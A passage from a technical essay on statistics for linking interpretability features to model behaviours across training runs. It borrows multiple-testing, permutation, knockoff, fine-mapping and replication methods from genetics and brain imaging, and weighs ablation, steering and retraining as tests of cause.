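Some of these tests are nearly duplicates. *Exome-wide association analysis reveals novel coding sequence variants associated with lipid traits* counts four correlated measures of blood fat as 3.41 independent traits and multiplies that number by the effective number of variants. Refusal rates on two similar sets of harmful requests would presumably count as little more than one behaviour.

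The size of an SAE's dictionary is another hidden choice, because researchers decide how many latents it has, whereas the size of a genome is fixed. Dudbridge and Gusnanto argue that a genetic threshold should reflect the whole genome, even if a study tests only part of it, because a variant does not become more plausible when its neighbours go untested. By the same reasoning, using a smaller SAE relaxes the Bonferroni threshold without making any of its latents more likely to matter.

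### Benjamini–Hochberg

Researchers who plan to follow up their findings may accept a few false ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/m

and reports the first k features. The threshold becomes more lenient as the number of findings grows. If the procedure reports 100 of 16,384 features with α = 0.05, the hundredth can have a p-value of 0.0003, which with 30 runs is a correlation of 0.61. If only one feature stands out, the threshold is the same as Bonferroni's.

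The guarantee holds for independent tests and for tests with certain kinds of positive correlation. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any kind of dependence but divides the threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 10.3 for 16,384 features.

Duplicate findings can also make the false discovery rate misleading. Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, explain that geneticists count findings by region of the genome, whereas the procedure counts individual variants. Suppose a search reports 95 latents that all respond to French and five unrelated latents that pass by chance. Only 5% of the reported latents are false discoveries, but five of the six distinct findings are false. Chen, Boehnke and colleagues therefore group correlated variants first and apply the procedure to the strongest variant in each group. This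 controlled the false discovery rate well in most of their simulations. Researchers could group latents in the same way.

### Shuffling the behaviour scores

A permutation test can handle correlated features without an estimate of the effective number of tests. To control the family-wise error rate, researchers:

1. Leave the feature table as it is and shuffle the behaviour scores among the runs.
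2. Correlate every feature with the shuffled scores and record the strongest correlation, ignoring its sign.
3. Repeat this, say, 10,000 times.
4. Report a feature only if its real correlation is stronger than 95% of the recorded ones.

Every shuffle keeps the feature table intact, so near-duplicate features don't raise the threshold more than they should. The test can also cover hidden comparisons if researchers repeat the whole search in each round, over all layers, SAEs and behaviours, and record the single strongest correlation. If there are several behaviours, each run's scores should be kept together when shuffled. *A phenome-wide association study (PheWAS)*, which tested many traits against many variants, shuffled its data this way to preserve the correlations among traits and among variants.

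Using the maximum also saves computation. Giving one feature its own permutation p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶ would take about 330,000 shuffles. Each shuffle takes little computation in an association study because nobody has to retrain the models. Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2024) did have to retrain a network for every shuffle in *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*, so they ran only ten and had to fit a curve to the results.

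The t-test can give p-values that are far too small for features that are zero in most models. Suppose a behaviour appears in only one of 30 runs, and 1,000 latents are each active in only one run. By chance, about 33 of these latents will be active in the run with the behaviour. Each then has a correlation of exactly 1 with the behaviour, and the t-test gives a p-value of zero. A permutation test would give the correct p-value, 1/30.

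As with the four families earlier, the number of possible arrangements limits how small the p-value can be. Suppose half the runs show a yes-or-no behaviour, and one feature is present in exactly those runs. With 20 runs, there are 184,756 ways to choose which ten show the behaviour, so the smallest possible p-value is about 5 × 10⁻⁶. That is above the Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 features, so even with this perfect match, the test needs at least 22 runs to reach significance.

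### Shuffling related models

Shuffling is valid only if the runs are exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of the scores would have been equally likely if the feature had no effect. Runs that differ only in their seed meet this condition. The nearest equivalent in genetics is a set of equally related strains. *Integrative QTL analysis of gene expression and chromatin accessibility identifies multi-tissue patterns* justifies free shuffling on the grounds that its panel of mouse strains is equally related, although later simulations showed that this was not quite true.

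Free shuffling breaks the link between lineage and behaviour, so a feature that merely marks a family, as in the two-family example, looks far more surprising than it is. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, showed this with brain scans of about 500 people, many of them twins or other siblings. With free shuffling, four small brain areas appeared to be associated with height, weight or body mass index, even after correction for the number of places tested. When they allowed exchanges only between siblings of the same type and between whole families with the same structure, none of the four associations remained significant.

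In the simulations, free shuffling failed only when both variables clustered by family, which matches the rule for effective sample size. Restricted shuffling kept false positives at the nominal rate but slightly reduced power.

For models, the simplest version is to shuffle scores within each lineage, or within each combination of training settings, and still record the maximum over all features. *Detecting parent of origin and dominant QTL* did the equivalent with commercial chickens, swapping genotypes only among offspring of the same mother and recording the highest test statistic in each of 1,000 rounds. A crossed design like that of Li and colleagues needs more care because runs share weight seeds and data orders. Researchers can reorder the five weight seeds and the three data orders as whole groups, which allows 5! × 3! = 720 arrangements within each setting.

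If every model is related to every other by a different amount, there may be no groups to shuffle within. *Genome-Wide Association Mapping of Quantitative Traits in Outbred Mice* describes a solution. The researchers simulated a trait in which related mice had similar values, then replaced each simulated value with the real value of the same rank. This reorders the real data while keeping relatives' values similar.

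Yes-or-no traits need a different method because their variance depends on their average. Mbatchou, Abney and McPeek (2023), in *BRASS*, subtract each individual's expected value, remove the correlation between relatives, shuffle what remains and then reverse the first two steps. They compared seven methods in simulations, and theirs was the only one that never produced significantly too many false positives. But they computed the relatedness matrix from the same variants that caused the trait, and researchers who study released models have no measure of relatedness nearly as good.

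Like other corrections for ancestry, restricted shuffling cannot account for unrecorded relatedness, and shuffling within families has no power to detect the effect of a feature that never varies within a family. In the simulations of *The impact of a fine-scale population stratification on rare variant association test*, permutations that took ancestry into account worked well for clearly distinct populations but left too many false positives when the populations differed only slightly.

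### Power and the winner's curse

A strict threshold prevents most false discoveries, but in a small study it also prevents nearly all true ones. The table shows this effect for a feature whose true correlation with the behaviour is 0.3, in a search through 16,384 features with a Bonferroni correction.

| Independent runs | Correlation needed | Chance of detection | Average correlation when detected |
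|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.05% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 5% | 0.48 |
| 270 | 0.28 | 64% | 0.33 |

The study would need about 320 runs for an 80% chance of detection, compared with about 85 for a single test at p < 0.05.

The last column shows the winner's curse. With 30 runs, a feature with a true correlation of 0.3 can pass only if chance raises its observed correlation to at least 0.74, so every reported correlation is more than twice the true value. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't solve this, because it doesn't account for the selection. With 270 runs, the reported correlations are only about 10% too high.

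Low power also makes the findings less credible. Suppose 1% of the features, or 164, have a true correlation of 0.3 and the rest have none. A study with 30 runs will then make an average of 0.08 true discoveries and 0.05 false ones. Most such studies will find nothing, and nearly 40% of the discoveries made across them will be false. This can happen even when the Bonferroni correction works as intended, because it limits how often a study reports a false positive, not the share of reported features that are false.

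Geneticists treat surprisingly large effects from small samples as a warning sign. *Insufficient evidence for natural selection associated with the Black Death* criticises a well-known scan of ancient DNA for "implausibly large estimated effects due to small sample sizes", inadequate correction, and explanations devised after seeing the results. To check one of the scan's main findings, the critics shuffled the labels for who had died before and after the plague, then reran the original analysis. Interpretability researchers could do the same with any published search that has public code and data.

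### Knockoffs

Each of the tests so far considers one feature at a time, so a feature can pass merely because it is correlated with another that matters. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried a method that tests whether a latent carries information that the other latents lack, while controlling the false discovery rate. It adds a synthetic copy of every feature, called a knockoff. The knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original has, but no information about the outcome beyond what the originals provide. A single regression then includes both, and each feature j gets the score

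Wⱼ = |coefficient of feature j| − |coefficient of its knockoff|

If feature j adds nothing, it is as likely to have a smaller coefficient than its knockoff as a larger one. The number of features with W ≤ −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have W ≥ t. The method reports all features with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

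where q is the target false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-70M. The outcome was whether a sentence from a film review was positive. Of the 512 most active latents, 129 passed with q = 0.1. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had an equally strong negative score.

The paper concludes that about a quarter of highly active latents encode information about sentiment and that the other three quarters are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion does not follow, because the method limits false positives among the latents it selects but not the number of real ones it misses. A latent can also be strongly correlated with sentiment and still not be selected because another latent carries the same information. If two latents are near-duplicates, the regression may pick either.

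The guarantee is approximate because Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution, while SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-scoring latents was active on only about 5% of inputs. A knockoff of such a latent takes negative values and is almost never exactly zero, so it is easy to tell from the original, which violates the assumption behind the formula. Knockoffs are also random, and the study used a single draw, so it's unclear how many of the 129 would pass with another. One could check both problems by simulating outcomes that depend on a known set of real latents and counting the false discoveries.

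The rows of the table were 4,096 sentences run through a single model, so the result is not evidence about differences between models. A random network might well pass too, because random activations contain enough information to predict sentiment. Passing also does not show that changing a latent would change the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) makes this point about error-controlled selection in general.

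Applying this method across runs would require one row per run and features that match across all of them. Enkhbayar notes that the method needs more rows than features, which is why he kept only 512 latents. He had eight rows per latent, and the same ratio in an association study with 512 features would require 4,096 training runs. The collection of 1,000 image classifiers could support perhaps a hundred features at that ratio. Researchers with 30 runs would have to combine their features into a handful of groups. But with q = 0.1, the formula yields either no discoveries or at least ten, because even with no negative scores the ratio is 1 divided by the number reported, so a study with only a handful of groups could never find anything.

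With knockoffs, researchers can learn how features are correlated from rows without an outcome, such as people whose DNA is on record but whose health is not. This helps geneticists more than it would help here, because training a model takes much more compute than measuring its behaviour, so there is little to gain from runs without a score. The runs would also have to be independent, or the knockoffs would have to reproduce how they are related.

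### A scan or a few hypotheses

Arguably, researchers with few runs should test a few hypotheses stated in advance instead of scanning thousands of features. With 30 runs and a true correlation of 0.3, a single planned test at p < 0.05 has a 37% chance of detecting the correlation, and each of five planned tests with a Bonferroni correction has a 17% chance. In the scan, the chance was 0.05%. Li and colleagues' p = 0.007 for one kind of attention head in 79 language models is decent evidence for a single well-motivated hypothesis, but in a scan of 16,384 features, more than 100 unrelated features would be expected to have p-values that low by chance.

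Everything then depends on how good the hypotheses are. Dudbridge and Gusnanto imagine a researcher who picks one variant at random, tests only that variant and gets p = 0.05. No correction is necessary, yet it would be absurd to believe the result. For a test with false-positive rate α and power 1 − β,

odds after a significant result = odds before × (1 − β)/α

With α = 0.05 and 80% power, a significant result multiplies the odds that an effect is real by 16. Even odds become 16:1. If ten of 16,384 features matter and the researcher picks one at random, a significant result raises the odds from about 1:1,600 to 1:100. At 37% power, it multiplies the odds by only about seven. Candidate-gene studies were disappointing largely because geneticists had overestimated the odds before testing, and interpretability researchers have no record of estimating them better.

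It can also be hard to tell whether a hypothesis came before the data. *Increased frequency of rare damaging variants in PLIN4* reports an association between a gene and anorexia with p = 10⁻⁵, which is far from meeting the genome-wide threshold. The paper argues for correcting for only 32 candidate genes, and the result easily passes that test. But the candidates came from a screen of a family affected by anorexia. When the analysis drops one of the 154 patients, apparently the one from that family, the p-value becomes three and a half times larger. The result still passes, but a weaker one might not have. Researchers who choose candidate features by looking at a few of the models should likewise leave those models out of the test.

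A short list can also only contain what researchers have already thought of, which leaves out most SAE latents. Researchers can test a short list and scan the other features in the same study by splitting the permitted error rate. They might allow 0.025 for five hypotheses that they write down before seeing any behaviour scores, and 0.025 for the scan. With 30 runs, the split raises the required correlation only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.75 in the scan and from 0.46 to 0.50 for each of the five hypotheses.

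## Intervention experiments: whether an associated feature affects the behaviour

An association can remain significant after every correction described so far and still involve the wrong feature. Genome-wide association studies (GWAS) have the same problem. Neighbouring variants are correlated (linkage disequilibrium), so a significant result identifies a region of the genome rather than a single variant. The variant that affects the trait may be any of hundreds in that region, and the researchers may not have measured it.

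Features in models are correlated, as genetic variants on a chromosome are. An SAE may split one direction into two latents, such as one for French prose and one for French verse. Two features may also respond to the same inputs or form during the same phase of training. Correlated features can lie in different layers, so researchers can't find them all by searching near the feature they've linked to the behaviour.

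### A feature with no effect

Suppose feature x₁ affects a behaviour and has a correlation of 0.6 with it across runs. Feature x₂ has no effect, but its correlation with x₁ is 0.9. Its correlation with the behaviour is then

0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

so it shows 90% of the association. In a study of 30 independent runs, x₂ will have the stronger observed correlation about 18% of the time. It takes almost 100 runs to bring this down to 5%.

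A regression that includes both features can separate them, but it needs many more runs. An 80% chance of detecting x₁ takes about 20 runs when x₁ is the only feature in the regression, and about 80 when x₂ is also included. If the two features had a correlation of 0.99, it would take about 700.

When inputs are correlated, different training runs can also rely on different inputs. Sharma, Durand and colleagues (2020), in *Deep interpretability for GWAS*, trained small networks to predict a simulated trait from 10,000 variants, ten of which affected it. They scored how much each network relied on each variant. Two networks with the same architecture and data but different seeds relied on different subsets, and their top ten variants included different numbers of the true causes. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to correlations among the variants and recommended interpreting several seeds.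 The evidence is weak, since they show only one such pair and one network fitted new data somewhat better than the other. If language models do the same with correlated features, no single feature will be strongly associated with the behaviour, even though every run uses at least one of them.

### Fine-mapping and credible sets

Geneticists use fine-mapping to narrow a region down to the variants most likely to matter. The variant with the smallest p-value is an obvious candidate, but as *Improving the coverage of credible sets in Bayesian genetic fine-mapping* notes, it may merely be correlated with the cause. Researchers therefore compute a Bayes factor for each variant, which measures how much better the data fit an effect of that variant than no effect. If every variant was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that variant j is the cause is

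Pⱼ = BFⱼ / Σₖ BFₖ

They rank the variants and add them to a list until the probabilities sum to, say, 95%. The list is called a credible set.

For N independent runs, a rough Bayes factor for a feature with correlation r is (1 − r²)^(−N/2), up to a constant that cancels. Here is an invented group of four correlated features measured in 30 runs:

| Feature | Correlation with the behaviour | Probability of being the cause |
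|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 59% |
| B | 0.57 | 27% |
| C | 0.54 | 13% |
| D | 0.40 | 1% |

The 95% credible set contains A, B and C. If 100 runs gave the same correlations, A would have a probability of 93%, and the set would contain only A and B.

According to *Fine Mapping of Type 2 Diabetes Susceptibility Loci*, the method assumes that the causal variant has been tested and is the only one in the region. Both assumptions are doubtful for features. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs missed most of the known features in synthetic data, and the probabilities add up to 100% even if the real cause is missing from the table. The method also requires the group to contain a cause. Each of the other features in a scan of 16,384 has a Bayes factor of at least 1 on this scale, so together they would outweigh these four by 12 to 1.

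*From GWAS Signals to Molecular Mechanisms* notes that credible sets remain large where linkage disequilibrium extends over long distances or the sample has little ancestral diversity. Combining populations helps because the correlations between variants differ from one population to another. *CXCL12 regulates coronary artery dominance in diverse populations* combines them using a method that also allows for several causes in one region. Researchers could likewise look for a model family in which A and B are less correlated, though the two may be correlated wherever the training data are similar.

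### Why activations do not determine the effect of an edit

Researchers can also change a feature and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Ablation replaces the feature's activation with zero or another fixed value, and steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations. Guo and colleagues proved in October 2026 that data on activations and outputs alone do not, in general, determine the effect of such an edit.

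Let H be a model's activations on a prompt and F(H) its output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. For a small edit Δ, the average effect is approximately

α = average of Δ·∇F(H)

where the gradient ∇F gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each activation. Now take a direction ζ perpendicular to every difference between the observed activations, and let x₁ be one of those activations. The function

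F′(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁)

equals F on every observed prompt, so all correlations and test statistics are the same for both. But the predicted effect of an edit changes by ζ·Δ, which can take any value unless the edit is itself a combination of the observed differences. In their experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the differences between them.

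Guo and colleagues then compared α with the prediction of a linear probe, which regresses the output on a feature. They split the gap into three parts:

- Curvature: the slope fitted across prompts differs from the model's average sensitivity to a small change.
- Omitted variables: other activations vary with the feature in natural text, but the edit leaves them alone.
- Uneven edits: the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together across prompts, as can happen when researchers ablate a feature that is rarely active.

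The omitted-variable part of the association is tagging, where a feature predicts the behaviour because it is correlated with another feature that affects it. In the simplest example, two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first activation has a slope of 1, but changing only that activation has no effect on the output.

One study tested how well gradients and probes predict the effects of ablating single SAE latents, using four language models and 11 tasks. Among ablations that had any effect, gradients predicted the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases and probes in 17% to 35%. The probes' figures are worse than guessing partly because a prediction of zero counted as an error. The probes read only the last position in the prompt, so they predicted no effect for latents active only at earlier positions.

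Gradients can also mislead, because they describe the effects of small changes. For most latents, steering at five times the maximum activation had an effect that differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half. In one example, an activation x is equally often 0 or 2, and the output is x²/4. Ablation lowers the output by 0.5 on average, as the probe predicts, while the gradient predicts a fall of 1.

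### From prompts to models

All of this concerns prompts within one model. The argument about omitted variables also applies to comparisons between models, because runs with more of one feature may also have more of another. Curvature can also matter there, for example if a feature has an effect only up to a threshold. The basic proof applies even more strongly, since 30 runs differ in at most 29 independent directions and each run has its own function F. The accuracy of gradients does not carry over, because a gradient predicts the effect of editing one finished model, not what would have happened had training produced more of the feature.

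Researchers can still link the two levels by making the same edit in every run. If yᵢ is run i's score and yᵢ′ its score after ablation, the regression slopes satisfy

slope of y on x = slope of (y − y′) on x + slope of y′ on x

Suppose the original slope is 43 points per unit, as in the invented table at the start, and the slope after ablation is 30. The ablation has removed 13 of the 43 points. If the feature were a pure tag, the slope would stay at 43. The slope would rise for a feature like the sign-matching heads, which predict a rule but work against it.

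The replacement value affects what an ablation tests. A common form of ablation replaces a feature's activation with its average in the same model. If runs are being compared on that average, the edit leaves it unchanged in every run, so it tests whether the feature's variation between prompts matters. To test whether differences between runs matter, researchers have to set the feature to the same value in every run.

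Tagging can also affect ablations of whole groups. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two kinds of attention head in 12 models: induction heads, and function-vector heads, which represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Few heads were among the top 2% for both, but heads that scored highly for one usually scored well above average for the other. Ablating the top induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks learned from examples. But in models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads. Sparing those heads resembles including both features in a regression. It cannot show which property matters in the heads that have both, because those heads stayed intact.

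### Backups and counterweights

An ablation may have little effect because other parts of the model compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this compensation between whole layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it for many individual attention heads, though there it was only partial.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. In a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to someone, three attention heads help the model answer "Mary". Removing all three reduces the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28 from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well causes a reduction 1.9 times as large as expected from the separate effects.

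A completely dormant backup head looks like an irrelevant head in the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each head twice, before and after removing the three main heads, and rank heads by how much their effect grows. This method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. It requires knowing the main heads in advance, and a researcher who has just found an association usually doesn't know them.

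Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation, which is that some of these components oppose the main signal all the time and ablating the signal only removes that opposition. They varied the strength of the main signal in steps in four models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 downstream components, 52 pushed against the signal in proportion to its strength, and 16 reinforced it. The components were chosen for their links to words about truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. A component that opposes the signal could be associated with a behaviour across runs even though it works against that behaviour.

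Their work also shows why the same ablation can be a larger edit in one run than in another. They express an edit as a dose λ, where 1 is the normal activation and −1 is the activation for the opposite answer. Suppose a feature's activation is 4 for true statements and 2 for false ones in run A, but 2 and 0 in run B. For a true statement, setting the activation to zero is a dose of −3 in run A and −1 in run B. Comparing the two ablation effects would confuse the feature's importance with the size of the edit.

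### Edits outside the normal range

Edits can also put a model in a state that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such shifts with several standard methods, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, but it undermines the conclusion if it triggers a pathway that the model never normally uses, especially if that pathway happens to produce the expected answer.

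*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether researchers could detect when an intervention produces the expected answer through a pathway that is normally inactive. Liu and Chen planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts but could respond to unusual activations. Among interventions that produced the expected answer, distance from the nearest normal activations poorly predicted which ones had worked through a planted pathway. On a task about pronouns, it did worse than guessing in every model. Checking for unusual activity in later layers worked much better, unless the planted pathway kept every neuron within its normal range.

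Planted pathways show that the problem can occur, and the same check on unmodified models gives some idea of how common it is. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task did, but only when the interventions were optimised under a constraint that excluded the natural signal. Simple ablations and modest steering are probably safer than edits optimised to produce a chosen answer.

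A good control is an edit of the same size with different content. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses this control on an image model, keeping the size and position of each ablation but breaking its relation to what the block computed. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares the top induction head with 24 random heads. In three small models, ablating the induction head harmed copying significantly more than ablating random heads, but ablating the non-attention part of the same layer did comparable or greater damage.

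### Changing what forms during training

The most natural question about an association across runs is whether a model would behave differently if the feature had developed differently. Ablation and steering can't settle this because they change a finished model, which has already adapted to its features. If the feature had never formed, the model might have learned a substitute, or failed to learn something that depended on it. One way to test this is to intervene during training, as Chen and colleagues did by penalising syntactic attention.

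Şahin, Feucht and colleagues applied the idea to induction heads in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). They trained a billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on words it could predict by copying an earlier phrase, which removed 31.7% of the training signal. Only one attention head ever matched repeated patterns strongly, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66%.

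The model still learned tasks from a few examples, such as naming a country's capital. Over 34 tasks whose answers cannot in general be copied, it averaged 19.5%, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. When the examples never contained the correct answer, it did better than the ordinary model (22.1% vs 15.1%). Ignoring the same number of words at random barely affected copying, so the choice of words mattered. However, the main comparison has one seed per condition, and the random control covers only the first quarter of training.

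In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) instead increased induction-head activity by adding short sequences of repeated random tokens to the training data while keeping total computation fixed. Performance on few-shot tasks did not consistently improve. Ablating the top induction heads caused the largest relative drop in performance in models trained only on natural text, so the extra activity seems to have been partly redundant.

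Together, the two experiments suggest that induction heads and the ability to learn such tasks emerge together mainly because they belong to the same phase of training. The experiments do not refute Olsson and colleagues' claim as they measured it, by the drop in loss from early to late in a text. That measure got worse in Şahin and colleagues' model, as expected if it mostly reflects copying. Whether a feature affects "in-context learning" therefore depends on how that behaviour is scored.

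Researchers can also hold chosen activations fixed throughout training, as *What needs to go right for an induction head?* does in small transformers on synthetic data. This targets a mechanism more directly than changing the training data does, but researchers must know where the mechanism will form.

### Choosing a test

| Test | What it changes | What an effect suggests | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
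| Ablation | Fixes the feature at one value in a finished model | The model uses the feature | Backups hide the effect, or the edit does general damage |
| Steering | Raises or lowers the feature in a finished model | The behaviour responds to the feature at that strength | Strong edits act through unusual pathways |
| Retraining | Changes how much of the feature develops | The feature's development matters | The new training also changes other features |

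Retraining models to change the feature comes closest to testing whether differences in the feature between runs cause differences in behaviour. However, dividing the average change in behaviour by the average change in the feature estimates the effect of one unit of the feature only if the new training affects the behaviour in no other way. Controls such as random masking make that assumption more plausible but don't prove it.

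Retraining takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to ablate and steer features in every run first, and retrain only for the few that still look important. Researchers can then train each seed twice, with and without the change to training, and compare the pairs. If the change had no systematic effect, each pair would be equally likely to differ in either direction, so three pairs that all differ as predicted give a one-sided p-value of 1/8, and five give 1/32.

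## Replication studies: what a second sample of models must show

Even if researchers are convinced that a feature affects a behaviour in the runs they studied, they don't know whether the association holds in other models. To find out, they need a replication set, a second sample of models that were not used to discover the association. Researchers in genetics and brain imaging learned from many failed replications how large and independent such a sample has to be.

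### Candidate genes for depression

Before genome-wide studies became affordable, geneticists usually chose a gene whose biology seemed relevant to a trait and tested a few variants in it. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2013 review, researchers had tested almost 200 such candidate genes for links with depression, and few groups agreed. Pooling the available studies for 26 of the genes gave a significant result for only seven. Even the pooled samples could be small. One analysis of a serotonin receptor gene combined seven studies but had only 768 patients and 6% power, and 80% power would have required a sample of about 56,000.

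Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested the 18 genes most studied for links to depression, each of which had been studied at least ten times. They preregistered their analyses and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence for any of the earlier associations, and as a group the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes. They concluded that most of the reported associations were probably false positives. One large preregistered test is therefore better evidence about an association than a long list of papers reporting it.

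### The 2007 replication criteria

Geneticists also disagreed about what counted as a replication. A study of Irish families linked the gene DTNBP1 to schizophrenia, and other European studies seemed to confirm the link, but the studies disagreed about which variants raised the risk. *Reporting and evaluating genetic association studies* notes that some researchers may even have counted a result as a replication when the variant had the opposite effect.

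The US National Cancer Institute and National Human Genome Research Institute convened a group to decide what should count as replication in association studies. The table lists the criteria the group proposed in *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (NCI–NHGRI Working Group on Replication in Association Studies, 2007), with a possible counterpart for each in studies of models.

| Criterion in genetics | Counterpart for models |
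|---|---|
| The sample is large enough to distinguish the proposed effect from no effect | Enough runs, after allowing for relatedness |
| The data are independent, and preferably not half of one well-powered study | Newly trained runs, or families absent from the discovery set |
| The trait is the same or very similar | The same behaviour score |
| The population is similar, and the report describes notable differences | The same recipe, or a clear account of what changed |
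| The effect has the same direction and a similar size, for the same variant or a near-perfect proxy | The same sign and a similar slope, for a feature matched by the same rule |
| The result is significant under the first study's genetic model | The original regression comes before any alternative |
| Where possible, a joint analysis gives a smaller p-value than the first study | The same |
| The report gives a strong reason for choosing the variants | A list of the features carried forward, with reasons |
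| The report is as detailed as the first one | The same, with the SAEs, prompts and code |

A joint analysis makes good use of the data, but it includes the original runs, where the association was selected because it was strong. The slope estimate should therefore come from the replication set alone.

The working group recommended testing a similar population first and different ones later. Failure to replicate in a different population doesn't necessarily refute the original finding. For example, variants in the gene TCF7L2 had somewhat different associations with diabetes in West Africa and East Asia, which helped geneticists narrow down the region of the gene that matters.

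A null result is informative only if the study had enough power and measured the same trait in a comparable population. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* argues that even well-designed genome-wide studies will be very hard to replicate. Biderman and colleagues describe a machine learning case in which researchers predicted that language models would be more likely to memorise text seen late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later work with better methods confirmed the prediction. Researchers who keep refining their methods until they get the answer they expect can also end up supporting a false claim, so it helps that the later evidence came from more than one study.

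### Brain-wide association studies

Brain-wide association studies relate differences in people's brains to differences in their abilities or mental health. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues used three datasets with about 50,000 people in total in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (2022). In their main sample of 3,928 children, the median absolute correlation was 0.01. The strongest 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. A typical brain imaging study has about 25 participants, which gives a correlation a 99% confidence interval of ±0.52.

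With the children split into two groups of 1,964, only 25% of associations replicated at p < 0.05. With fewer than 500 people per group, the rate was around 5%. A replication required a significant result with the same sign in both groups, so the rate is roughly the square of the power in each group, and 25% corresponds to a power of 50%. Correcting for multiple tests made replication less likely. A study needed 2,200 people to have 80% power to detect correlations of about 0.06, or 9,500 with the correction.

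Marek and colleagues also predicted traits from many brain measures at once. On average, the predictions correlated with the real values at 0.46 in the discovery set but only 0.17 in the replication set. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that the 0.46 was measured on the same people used to fit the predictor. Testing this way gave a correlation of about 0.5 even when they shuffled the traits. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the predictor on part of the sample and tests it on the rest, removed the inflation.

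With cross-validation and a different algorithm, samples of 75 to 500 people were enough to replicate predictions of five out of six traits. With Marek and colleagues' algorithm, they were enough for only three. One of the six traits was age, and the data came from young adults scanned on a single machine, so Spisak and colleagues warn against generalising too far. In studies of models, combining features into one predictor might also reduce the number of training runs needed, but it would make it harder to tell which features matter.

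Better study designs can reduce the required sample further. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, compared ways of choosing participants for a study of age and grey matter. An 80% chance of replication required about 200 participants if most were near the middle of the age range, but fewer than 100 if the study favoured the youngest and oldest. In another dataset, scanning each person a second time increased the standardised effect by 156%, while further scans added little. These are effects of age, which tend to be larger than associations between brain and behaviour.

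The same approach could help a great deal with models. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.3 with a behaviour among ordinary runs, and researchers manage to double the feature's standard deviation without changing the slope or the noise. The correlation becomes

0.6 / √(0.6² + 0.91) = 0.53

A one-sided test then needs 21 runs instead of 68 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at p < 0.05. Researchers might start many runs, measure the feature early and finish only those with unusually high or low values. This would work only if early values predict final ones. Varying the training data might also increase the spread, but it would bring back the problem of hidden strata.

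### Grades of replication

Geneticists have long graded their evidence. Ioannidis, Boffetta and colleagues (2007), in *Assessment of cumulative evidence on genetic associations*, proposed three levels each for the amount of evidence, the extent of replication and protection from bias, which together make the evidence strong, moderate or weak. It makes sense to judge bias separately, because two studies with the same bias can agree perfectly. For models, a replication can be graded by what is new in the second sample:

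| Second sample | What a success makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts, same models | The association came from the particular prompts | Coincidence among these runs, and shared ancestry |
| New seeds, same recipe | The association was a coincidence in the first runs | Whether it depends on this dataset, size or recipe |
| New data or scale | It depends on the original dataset or size, whichever changed | Whether it depends on other parts of the recipe |
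| New lineage | It depends on one family's weights, data, teachers and recipe | Errors in a shared method of measurement |

None of the four rules out tagging, and they can't be strictly ranked. A survey of new model families covers more kinds of model than a set of new seeds does, but differences between the families can confound it.

New prompts are much weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a scan of thousands of features in 30 runs finds one with a correlation of 0.74 that is pure coincidence. If the feature and the behaviour score both have a reliability of 0.9 across sets of prompts, the expected correlation with new prompts is

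0.74 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.60

which gives p = 0.0005. The fluke "replicates" because the models are the same and still have the values that happened to line up. In newly trained runs, its expected correlation would be zero.

### Splitting models by lineage

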